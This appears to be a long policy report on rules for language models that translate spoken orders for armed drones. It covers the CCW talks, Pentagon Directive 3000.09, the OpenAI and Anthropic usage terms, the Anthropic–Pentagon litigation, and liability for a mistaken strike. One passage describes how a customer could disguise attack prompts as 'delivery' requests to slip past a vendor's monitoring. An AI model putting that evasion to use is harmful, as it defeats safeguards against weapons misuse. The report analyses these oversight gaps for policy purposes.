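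Turkey agreed that the talks should stay in the CCW and reach decisions by consensus. It opposed treating the report as a step towards a binding treaty, and it read "must" in the text as referring only to duties each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, so it did not want the report to imply that those rules bind every state.

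Løvold, who advocates a treaty, blames the United States and Russia for blocking binding rules. The United States already has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which it can change whenever it likes. A treaty would make that harder, which probably explains part of the US reluctance.

The states that want a treaty mainly argue that time is short and that general principles leave too much open. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not solve what the experts had failed to solve. Panama added that people need to stay in control so that a court can establish who is legally responsible for a violation.

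The Red Cross supported them. In an August paper, the ICRC (2026) judged that the draft elements captured much of the common ground but that a treaty would need several critical additions. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports a joint statement in which the Red Cross and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway".

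Many states supported a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for one, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign reported a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but this count covered states that supported a binding instrument in principle, which may not all have been ready to negotiate from a particular text.

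### The Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026, with a recommendation from In den Bosch's group that they endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The push failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, with Russia still objecting.

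The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, which need not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the 128 parties will keep talking until 2028. News organisations described the result quite differently. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) presented it as an agreement, but quoted a diplomat who said that military powers had imposed many obstacles.

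Both descriptions are defensible. The parties now have a date and a task that goes beyond general discussion. But they still decide by consensus, so Russia or any other party can block the instrument in 2028 as it could in 2026. Until then, an army that gives a drone order B has to obey the existing law of armed conflict, but the Geneva process has added no duty to show the operator a boundary, count the attacks or keep a link to the drone.

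### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American directive has more immediate force because military departments must follow it when they develop and field weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It chiefly requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

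Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and against what kind of target to use a weapon. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack, though people often think it requires such approval. The word "appropriate" lets the required level of judgement vary, so a system that shoots down incoming missiles may need less human involvement in each shot than a drone searching near a village.

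Several of the more technical requirements apply surprisingly well to spoken orders. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat them. They must complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or stop or ask the operator for further input. The interface must be understandable to trained operators and show them the system's status.

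The requirement about intentions is the most useful for a language-model layer. If the operator meant the road bridge and the model chose the railway bridge, the drone could follow its plan exactly and still attack in an area nobody intended. So testers would need to know what each speaker meant, as well as whether the drone reached the planned coordinates. The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate, so officials would have to decide whether misreading one order in 250 is acceptable.

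Developers also have to test a system again after significant changes. A company may replace a commercial model every few months, and a new version can interpret the same sentence differently. An army could keep using the old version until it had tested the new one, but only if its supplier kept the old one available or the army ran the model on its own computers.

### Senior review and its exemptions

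Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the weapon with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, whether the design allows appropriate human judgement and whether the testing supports it.

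The 2023 directive exempts four kinds of system from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are designed to work autonomously.
- Weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they aim at objects.
- Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels that are already deployed, again by attacking objects.
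- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as a jammer.

A drone that searches a tree line for vehicles to attack fits none of the defensive exemptions, even if a person supervises it. It needs the senior review unless a person must select each target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when an army would also be most eager to field drones that one person can command by voice.

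Under the first exemption, a drone's interface can determine whether it needs senior review. A drone that can only carry out orders like A is semi-autonomous and exempt. If engineers add a mode for orders like B, the drone loses the exemption, even if most units never use that mode.

| Drone and order | Geneva report | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Order A; the drone can attack only marked targets | Outside the description | Semi-autonomous; exempt from senior review |
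| Order A; the drone also has a mode for order B | Possibly inside, because of what the drone can do | Needs senior review because of the second mode |
| Order B; the drone can't attack without approval of each vehicle | Outside the description, because a person intervenes | Semi-autonomous; exempt from senior review |
| Order B; the drone attacks without asking | Inside the description | Autonomous; needs senior review |

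The two texts usually lead to the same classification, but the Geneva description depends on what a system is capable of, while the directive refers to what its makers designed or intended it to do. These can differ when the system uses a general-purpose model. Engineers might intend a drone to attack only marked trucks and rely on written instructions to the model to enforce this. If the model sometimes fails to follow those instructions and passes along an unmarked truck as a target, the drone is capable of something nobody designed it to do. It could then count as autonomous under the Geneva description but semi-autonomous under the directive. The testing that the directive requires should catch the fault, but a drone classified as semi-autonomous might never reach the officials who conduct the senior review.

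The third row of the table also shows how much the quality of the approval matters. The drone is semi-autonomous whether the person approving sees each vehicle for seven seconds or examines live video for a minute. The general duty to allow appropriate human judgement still applies, but no senior official has to ask how the approval step works in practice.

### A revision under way

In June 2026, President Trump told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). That month, the administration also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its policy.

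Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions without starting again. A small addition specifying whether an operator has "selected" a target by describing it in words that software then interprets would help with spoken orders. If the operator must have seen or marked the target, order B and some versions of the blue-truck order would need senior review. If a description is enough, a company could present almost any search-and-attack drone as semi-autonomous.

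A faster review would be compatible with either answer. Officials could approve a new version of a model quickly if the army already had a large set of recorded orders, each labeled with what the speaker meant, to test it on. Without such a set, a shorter review would mostly leave officials with less evidence. Changes to the directive can also affect company contracts that refer to it.

The Pentagon can change its directive without a vote in Congress, but Congress could put some requirements into law, where the Pentagon could not change them on its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had backed its own rules, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

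## What do the model makers' terms allow, and can they be enforced?

A company that sells a language model can set conditions that neither the Geneva report nor the Pentagon requires. It usually publishes rules on what customers may do with the model, called an acceptable-use policy, and negotiates separate terms with large customers such as governments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are most relevant to spoken drone orders, because bidders in the Pentagon's swarm contest proposed to use both companies' models. How far a company can enforce its rules depends mostly on where the model runs.

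### What an ordinary customer may do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is unusually specific about weapons. Customers may not use Claude to develop or operate software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to put weapons on drones. An ordinary customer therefore may not use Claude to translate order A for an armed drone, even if a person has marked both trucks and will approve each strike.

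This was less clear before. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* preserves an earlier version, which barred customers from producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring weapons but didn't mention operating them. A drone company could have argued that a model that only translates orders for a finished weapon isn't designing one. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, so the company may think the old wording already covered this case. The new policy took effect on 12 November 2026.

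Using Claude to operate even an unarmed military drone could break the policy. Customers may not use Claude to track people or their property without consent, and the policy lists "battlefield management" as an example. A reconnaissance drone that follows a truck would probably fall under this rule.

Anthropic's policy sets conditions for permitted drones, such as a delivery drone over a town, when they carry out the model's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it at any time. If the connection to Anthropic's service fails, the drone must stop or hold a safe state, a stricter requirement than the Geneva report sets for armed drones. The drone itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must enforce limits such as speed and operating area, as the geofence did in the Irvine trials. These conditions don't apply if a qualified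 person reviews the waypoints or commands before the drone executes them, so a proper readback would be enough to lift them.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, are shorter. They bar customers from using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", which covers a spoken attack order even though the ban doesn't mention software or drones. Customers also need OpenAI's approval for any national security purpose, and they may not automate high-stakes national security actions without human review.

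### What a government may negotiate

Both companies make exceptions. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, and each one applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. So even when the public policy bars a use, an army still has to ask the company whether an exception is possible, and outsiders may never learn what the company decided.

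OpenAI's published principles for handling such requests leave more room for armed drones than its public policy suggests. OpenAI doesn't rule out work on targeting, though it promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of it. It refuses to support systems that find, choose and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by people. In its view, appropriate human judgement requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration and the area, but not "a human decision on every discrete system action".

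Order A would probably pass this test. Order B could also pass if a person had set the mission parameters, even if nobody approved each vehicle. As spoken, however, it doesn't pass because it doesn't specify the duration or the boundary. A reviewer at OpenAI would have to find out who or what filled in those values, and couldn't learn that from a bidder's description of the model as a translator.

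The principles warn that people may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it, and they require reviewers to look beyond whether a human is nominally in the loop. That gives a reviewer reason to question whether an operator with seven seconds per plan has enough time. OpenAI hasn't set a minimum, so its reviewers would have to decide how many seconds are enough.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

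Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began as a negotiation over an exception of this kind. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms looser than the public policy. Those terms permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

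In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

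Anthropic's chief executive explained his refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and attacking targets, might also prove necessary. He argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that the guardrails needed for them don't exist yet. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it hadn't accepted.

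This objection could stop applying as models improve, but Amodei thinks better technology makes the problem behind the objection to surveillance worse. The government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, and a capable model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

Amodei's definition is clear about order A, which he would allow, and about order B if nobody can intervene after launch. It is unclear about an operator who watches the drone and can stop it but doesn't approve each vehicle. That person is arguably still in the loop, or at least on the loop. Anthropic's swarm bid relied partly on such an operator, so the company seems to have interpreted its own limit fairly narrowly.

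Hegseth had met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

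The government took three measures, the first of them shortly before the deadline:

- On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out.
- A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the armed forces.
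- On 3 March, he formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon's conduct during these days was inconsistent. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the memo that called it a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that American forces kept using Claude in the war on Iran after the ban. A model built into military planning evidently takes time to replace.

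### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about sabotage to a contract dispute. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that argument and relied on the risk that a future version might contain deliberate flaws. Lin accepted throughout that the Pentagon may buy its AI from any supplier it likes.

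The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the second designation, in an order reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes their reasoning, which weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having a court manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

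The same judges upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and concluded that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks.

The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws, though they rest on very different views of the dispute. Lin's ruling removed the order to other agencies and the ban on ordinary business with contractors. The appeals court's ruling still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, even when a contractor would supply it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in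 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, a company building a voice-controlled drone can't offer the Pentagon a system that depends on Claude, no matter what the system does or how well it works.

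### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which bars using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract sets a narrower limit. It allows "all lawful purposes" but prohibits using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

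The word "independently" may exempt cases in which a person gives the order and the model works out the rest, which is how most companies would describe order B. The second qualification makes the limit depend on other rules, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. If no other rule requires human control over a particular strike, the clause doesn't forbid using OpenAI's model to direct the weapon.

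The Pentagon can also rewrite its policy, and it is already revising the directive. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change can't loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. A government lawyer could read that as the policy in force at the time. Other parts of the contract may settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

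If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon would have to keep applying the 2023 standard to OpenAI's models even after adopting a looser one for everyone else's. That would preserve the testing requirement, which is valuable because a model may interpret two similar orders differently. It wouldn't prohibit order B, because the 2023 directive already allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review. If OpenAI is wrong, officials could weaken the limit by editing a document the company has no say in.

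The Intercept (2026) objected at the time that OpenAI had released only fragments of the contract, leaving the public to trust the company, Trump and Hegseth. After such criticism, OpenAI obtained stricter wording on domestic surveillance within days. So the Pentagon was willing to write explicit limits into a contract, at least on that subject. The announced changes did not change the clause on weapons.

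OpenAI relies on a technical limit as well as on its written terms. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI argues that its technology therefore can't power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board.

This argument works for a drone that uses a language model to interpret camera images as it attacks, but not when the model is used only to interpret the order before take-off. A model in a data centre can turn order B into a search area and a list of target types. The drone can then carry out the attack with ordinary recognition software and no connection to OpenAI.

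OpenAI's other safeguards could catch such an order. The company runs its own classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses) and keeps security-cleared staff involved. Whether they would catch it depends on whether OpenAI considers a translated order to be directing an autonomous weapon under the contract.

### Who can see the order?

A vendor has the most power over a hosted model, which runs on computers the vendor controls and which customers reach over a network. Anthropic monitors use of its public service, can block some outputs as they are produced, and may suspend or end a customer's access. OpenAI also uses automated detection and revokes access when it finds people planning violence. If an unapproved customer typed order B into either service, the words alone would probably raise an alarm.

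But a drone company's software needn't send those words. It could prompt the model to choose positions for "delivery" and have another program release an explosive charge there. A clinic that flies medicine to villages could send the same prompt. A vendor can look for other clues, such as the customer's identity or maps of a front line, but it sees only the data that passes through its model.

The effect of cutting off a hosted model also depends on when it happens. Before launch, the operator loses a convenient planning tool but can still draw the search area by hand. If the model is planning during flight, what the drones do after losing it depends on a rule an engineer wrote beforehand. A vendor that discovers a forbidden attack under way therefore can't assume that ending access will stop it.

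On a classified network, the vendor may be unable to see how its model is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use were "purely contractual". The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't intervene. If an officer had used Claude to translate order B, Anthropic would have learned of it only from someone else.

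The model could still have refused on its own, because a model keeps its developer's training wherever it runs. So both courts could be right about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic had no switch, and the appeals court observed that the company's earlier choices about training could still frustrate a user. An army can find such refusals by testing, since a delivered model doesn't change until someone replaces it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

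OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs and updates its safety software in the Pentagon's classified cloud, which it claims lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had a firmer written ban but no way to check compliance. The Pentagon had objected to a vendor that might interfere during an operation, but a vendor that can update its classifiers is better placed to interfere than one that can't reach its model.

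### Once the model has been downloaded

With an open-weight model, the army has the parameters on its own computers. It can disconnect those computers from the internet, load the parameters onto a vehicle near the front and keep using them after the developer goes out of business. It can also train the model further, including to stop it from refusing requests. The licence is the developer's only remaining means of restricting how the army uses the model.

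Many licences contain no limit on military use. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025. Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for its Qwen3 models that April, as did OpenAI for the open-weight models it released that August. Both licences are standard software licences that permit use for any purpose, subject mainly to conditions about copyright notices. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence, which added a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name.

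Meta's terms for its Llama models barred military use, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American agencies and their contractors, which it later extended to some allies. By that November, researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had already described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on an early Llama model. Meta called this use unauthorised, but it had no account to close and no realistic prospect of suing a foreign army's research institute.

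Open weights weaken OpenAI's promise that any use of its "open-source technology" in the two swarm bids would comply with its usage policy. If the bidders run a downloaded model on their own machines, OpenAI can check compliance only by asking them, and none of the cloud safeguards in its Pentagon agreement would apply.

Armies have legitimate reasons to prefer a downloaded model. It still works when a jammer cuts the link, and its maker can't change it remotely, so earlier test results still apply. However, nobody outside the army can detect misuse.

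| Terms | Weapons and autonomy | Exceptions for governments | Enforcement | Translating an order for an armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public policy, November 2026 | Bars developing and operating weapons | By contract | Monitoring, blocking, loss of access | Barred |
| Anthropic's offer to the Pentagon, early 2026 | Bars lethal autonomous warfare | The offer was itself an exception | Contract only, after delivery | A allowed; B barred if nobody can intervene, otherwise unclear |
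| OpenAI's public policies, November 2026 | Bar weapons development, procurement and use | Case by case | Monitoring, loss of access | Barred without approval |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, March 2026 | Bars independent direction of autonomous weapons where other rules require human control | The agreement is itself an exception | OpenAI's classifiers and staff; termination | A allowed; B unclear |
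| Meta's Llama terms, 2024 | Bar military use | The United States, later some allies | Licence only | Barred for most armies; unclear for the excepted ones |
| MIT and Apache 2.0, as used by DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI in 2025 | No limit | None needed | None on use | Allowed |

### What DJI and Starlink could stop

Suppliers of ordinary goods have already tried to control how their products are used in the war in Ukraine. DJI, the dominant Chinese maker of small camera drones, suspended its business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it didn't want its products used in combat. Drones it had already sold stayed in use, and both armies and their volunteer suppliers bought more through shops and intermediaries in other countries. The suspension made DJI drones more expensive and slower to obtain, but it didn't let the company control how military units used them.

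SpaceX had far more power over Starlink, its satellite internet service, because a terminal is useless without the network. In 2022, Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russia's fleet with sea drones. He later said he hadn't wanted SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

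SpaceX had more trouble with users it didn't know about. Russian units obtained terminals through intermediaries and eventually mounted some on drones. In early 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals and cut off the rest. This worked because the ministry could tell the company which terminals belonged to its own side. Without that help, SpaceX would have had to guess who was using a terminal from its position and movement, and might have disconnected a Ukrainian brigade.

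An open-weight model is like a DJI drone, except that anyone can copy it for free, so a sales halt would accomplish even less. A hosted model is closer to Starlink, because its vendor can refuse a region, a customer or a type of use with immediate effect. But the Crimean case also shows why an army would hesitate to depend on such a service. Ukraine's commanders had planned an operation around a network whose owner could decide, for his own reasons, where it would work.

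### Should a company hold such a check?

The best argument for a model maker's restrictions is that the company knows things about the model that the customer doesn't. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". He didn't claim to know more about running a war. Similarly, a manufacturer might warn an air force not to fire its missile below a certain temperature, and few people would call that a veto. The trials of drone planners support Amodei's warning.

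At an appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but it is at least as good a reason not to use any such model for order B. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other vendors' models.

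A second argument is that the public rules have gaps, and a company's refusal can take effect while diplomats are still negotiating. Order B lacks some of the conditions Anthropic sets for civilian drones, such as a safe state when the link fails.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. His tone aside, the democratic objection is serious. Voters can remove a government that fights badly, but they can't remove the directors of a software company, whose judgement about a war may reflect the views of its staff, investors or customers abroad. OpenAI concedes the point in its principles, where it describes itself as "not elected" and unfit to oversee the government's use of AI, but it still reserves the right to refuse, as any seller does.

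Vendor control also raises a more immediate concern for soldiers, who can't wait for a company's approval while under fire. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Judge Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when a critical vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael, for example, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but an exception that depended on a phone call would have been bad for both the Pentagon and Anthropic.

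Much of this disagreement goes away if the company states its limits before the sale and can't change them afterwards. An army that knows in advance that a model won't translate attack orders can buy a different model or type in the coordinates. The danger to soldiers comes from surprise, whether the cause is a new classifier, an unexpected refusal or a chief executive who changes his mind about Crimea. On this reasoning, because Anthropic couldn't change the classified copy of Claude, that copy was safer for its users than the Pentagon feared, but also a weaker check on military use than Anthropic's supporters tend to assume.

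Stating limits in advance gives a company little influence if competitors will sell without them. Hegseth made this point to Amodei, and OpenAI's agreement followed within hours of the deadline. Companies can also abandon their own limits. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and no law required it to consult anyone. Such safeguards are useful while they last, but an army's conduct in ten years' time can't depend on them, because a later board can drop them.

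The government's response may also have made vendors less forthcoming. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If Anthropic is right, a vendor that finds its model misreads one order in 50 has a reason to keep quiet until it has signed the contract, and the Pentagon's testers would lose information they need.

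Varella draws a different lesson, citing five scholars who argue that companies can't be the final check on unreasonable government demands. The scholars want states to set much stricter legal standards. A government could do part of this without a treaty by requiring in its own purchasing rules that a person confirm the search area and that ordinary code enforce it. Every vendor would then face the same requirement, and none would have to choose between its policy and its largest customer.

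## Who answers for an attack that followed from a misread order?

Suppose an operator gives order B near a village. The language model turns "any vehicles" into a target list that covers everything on wheels. The readback shows the search area on a map with the words "targets: vehicles", and the operator confirms it. The drone finds a plumber's van under the trees and, with no approval step for individual vehicles, destroys it, killing the plumber.

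Besides the operator, four parties had a part in the attack: the commander who approved the mission, the state, the integrator (the company that built the drone system around a purchased model) and the company that made the model.

The model may not have made a mistake. The operator said "any vehicles", and a van is a vehicle. The model misread the order if the operator meant military vehicles. But if the operator didn't care what the drone hit, the model read the order correctly and the order itself was unlawful. The words and the plan are the same in both cases, so an investigator has to find out what the operator meant.

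### The operator

A prosecutor who charges the operator with the war crime of attacking civilians has to prove intent. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. An operator who expected the drone to hit army trucks neither meant to hit civilians nor knew that it would. The court's judges have held that recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough under this general rule.

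The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness could be enough. By that standard, a court could convict an operator who knew that villagers parked along the tree line and that the software interpreted "vehicles" broadly, but launched anyway. An operator who saw only the word "vehicles" on the screen may not have known the second fact, so a poor readback gives the operator a better defence.

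An honest mistake usually leads to discipline rather than criminal charges, as it did after a 2015 American attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan. A gunship crew was looking for a building held by the Taliban, but the coordinates led to an empty field. The crew searched nearby for a building that matched the description and attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The van's operator could expect similar treatment.

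### The commander

A commander who orders a crime is guilty of it, but this commander approved a search for enemy vehicles. Prosecutors would therefore turn to command responsibility. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

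"Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. A commander who had read test reports of the model including civilian cars in its target lists would have a weak defense. But this standard applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, and the model can't commit one. Military law can still punish a commander for neglecting a duty, usually with a much lighter penalty.

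### The state

The state has the fewest grounds for denying responsibility. Under a rule that dates from 1907, a country at war is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and it owes compensation if they break the law of war. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. The state can't blame the software either. The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems recorded in its December 2025 draft that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

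The plumber's family would still have to show that the attack broke a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target breaks one. The family would have a better argument under the duty to take feasible precautions. The army could easily have shown the operator the full target list before launch, so if it fielded a system that hid the list, it failed to take a feasible precaution.

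Enforcement is the bigger problem. International courts can usually hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted their authority, and the claimant is normally another state. National courts often refuse claims over combat. American law, for example, keeps the government immune from claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime. Armies sometimes pay families voluntarily, as the United States did after Kunduz, without admitting legal liability.

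### The integrator

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* removed some of military contractors' protection from lawsuits. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in the attack, sued Fluor for negligence. Lower courts had dismissed the case because it arose from combat activities under military command.

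The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that a contractor isn't protected just because the harm happened in a war, and that the government must have ordered or authorised the conduct at issue. For faulty equipment, an older case, *Boyle*, protects the supplier only if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers involved.

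If the Pentagon had specified that "vehicles" must include everything on wheels, the integrator could meet the first two conditions and would need to show that it had given a warning. If the specifications didn't define the word, the integrator would generally not have this defence, but it might point to the readback. Suits can also fail if the conduct was the military's own decision, and the integrator would argue that the operator made that decision by confirming the plan. A confirmation screen can therefore protect the company that designed it, even if the screen left out information the operator needed.

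Even after Hencely's victory, the plumber's family would face several obstacles. The court let his suit continue but didn't find Fluor liable. He was an American suing in South Carolina, where two Fluor subsidiaries are based. A foreign family would have to find a court willing to hear the case and then obtain evidence about a military operation. The dissenting judges warned that lawsuits could expose sensitive combat documents and discourage companies from taking military work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*.

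### The model's maker

A commercial model is close to what the Supreme Court calls a "stock model", a product the government buys as is. Suppliers of such products generally can't use the *Boyle* defence, because the government didn't ask for the feature that caused the harm.

The family would still have to prove that the product was defective. That would be hard, because the model treated a van as a vehicle, which is correct in almost every other setting. Under American law, a component supplier is also usually liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier helped build it into the final product. A company that published open weights and never heard of the integrator has a good defence, but one that adapted its model for the drone, or keeps staff and safety software in the military's cloud, is at greater risk of liability. Product liability could thus discourage the close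 involvement that lets a vendor notice misuse.

New EU rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treat software as a product, but they don't determine whether this model was defective.

Company employees could in principle face criminal charges too. In September, according to a United Nations transcript, a legal adviser for one observer group reminded the experts in Geneva that people who design, program or test a weapon may bear individual responsibility. But an engineer who improved a model's accuracy with everyday English and knew nothing about the drone lacks the knowledge or purpose that such charges require.

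### Is there a responsibility gap?

Quite possibly, no court would convict anyone or hold anyone liable for the plumber's death. Some philosophers think better laws wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody would deserve the blame.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for everything it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

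Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and he argued that neither the programmers, the commander nor the machine could fairly do so. The programmers may have warned users about the weapon's limits, and an autonomous system is supposed to make choices they didn't foresee. The commander can't control those choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

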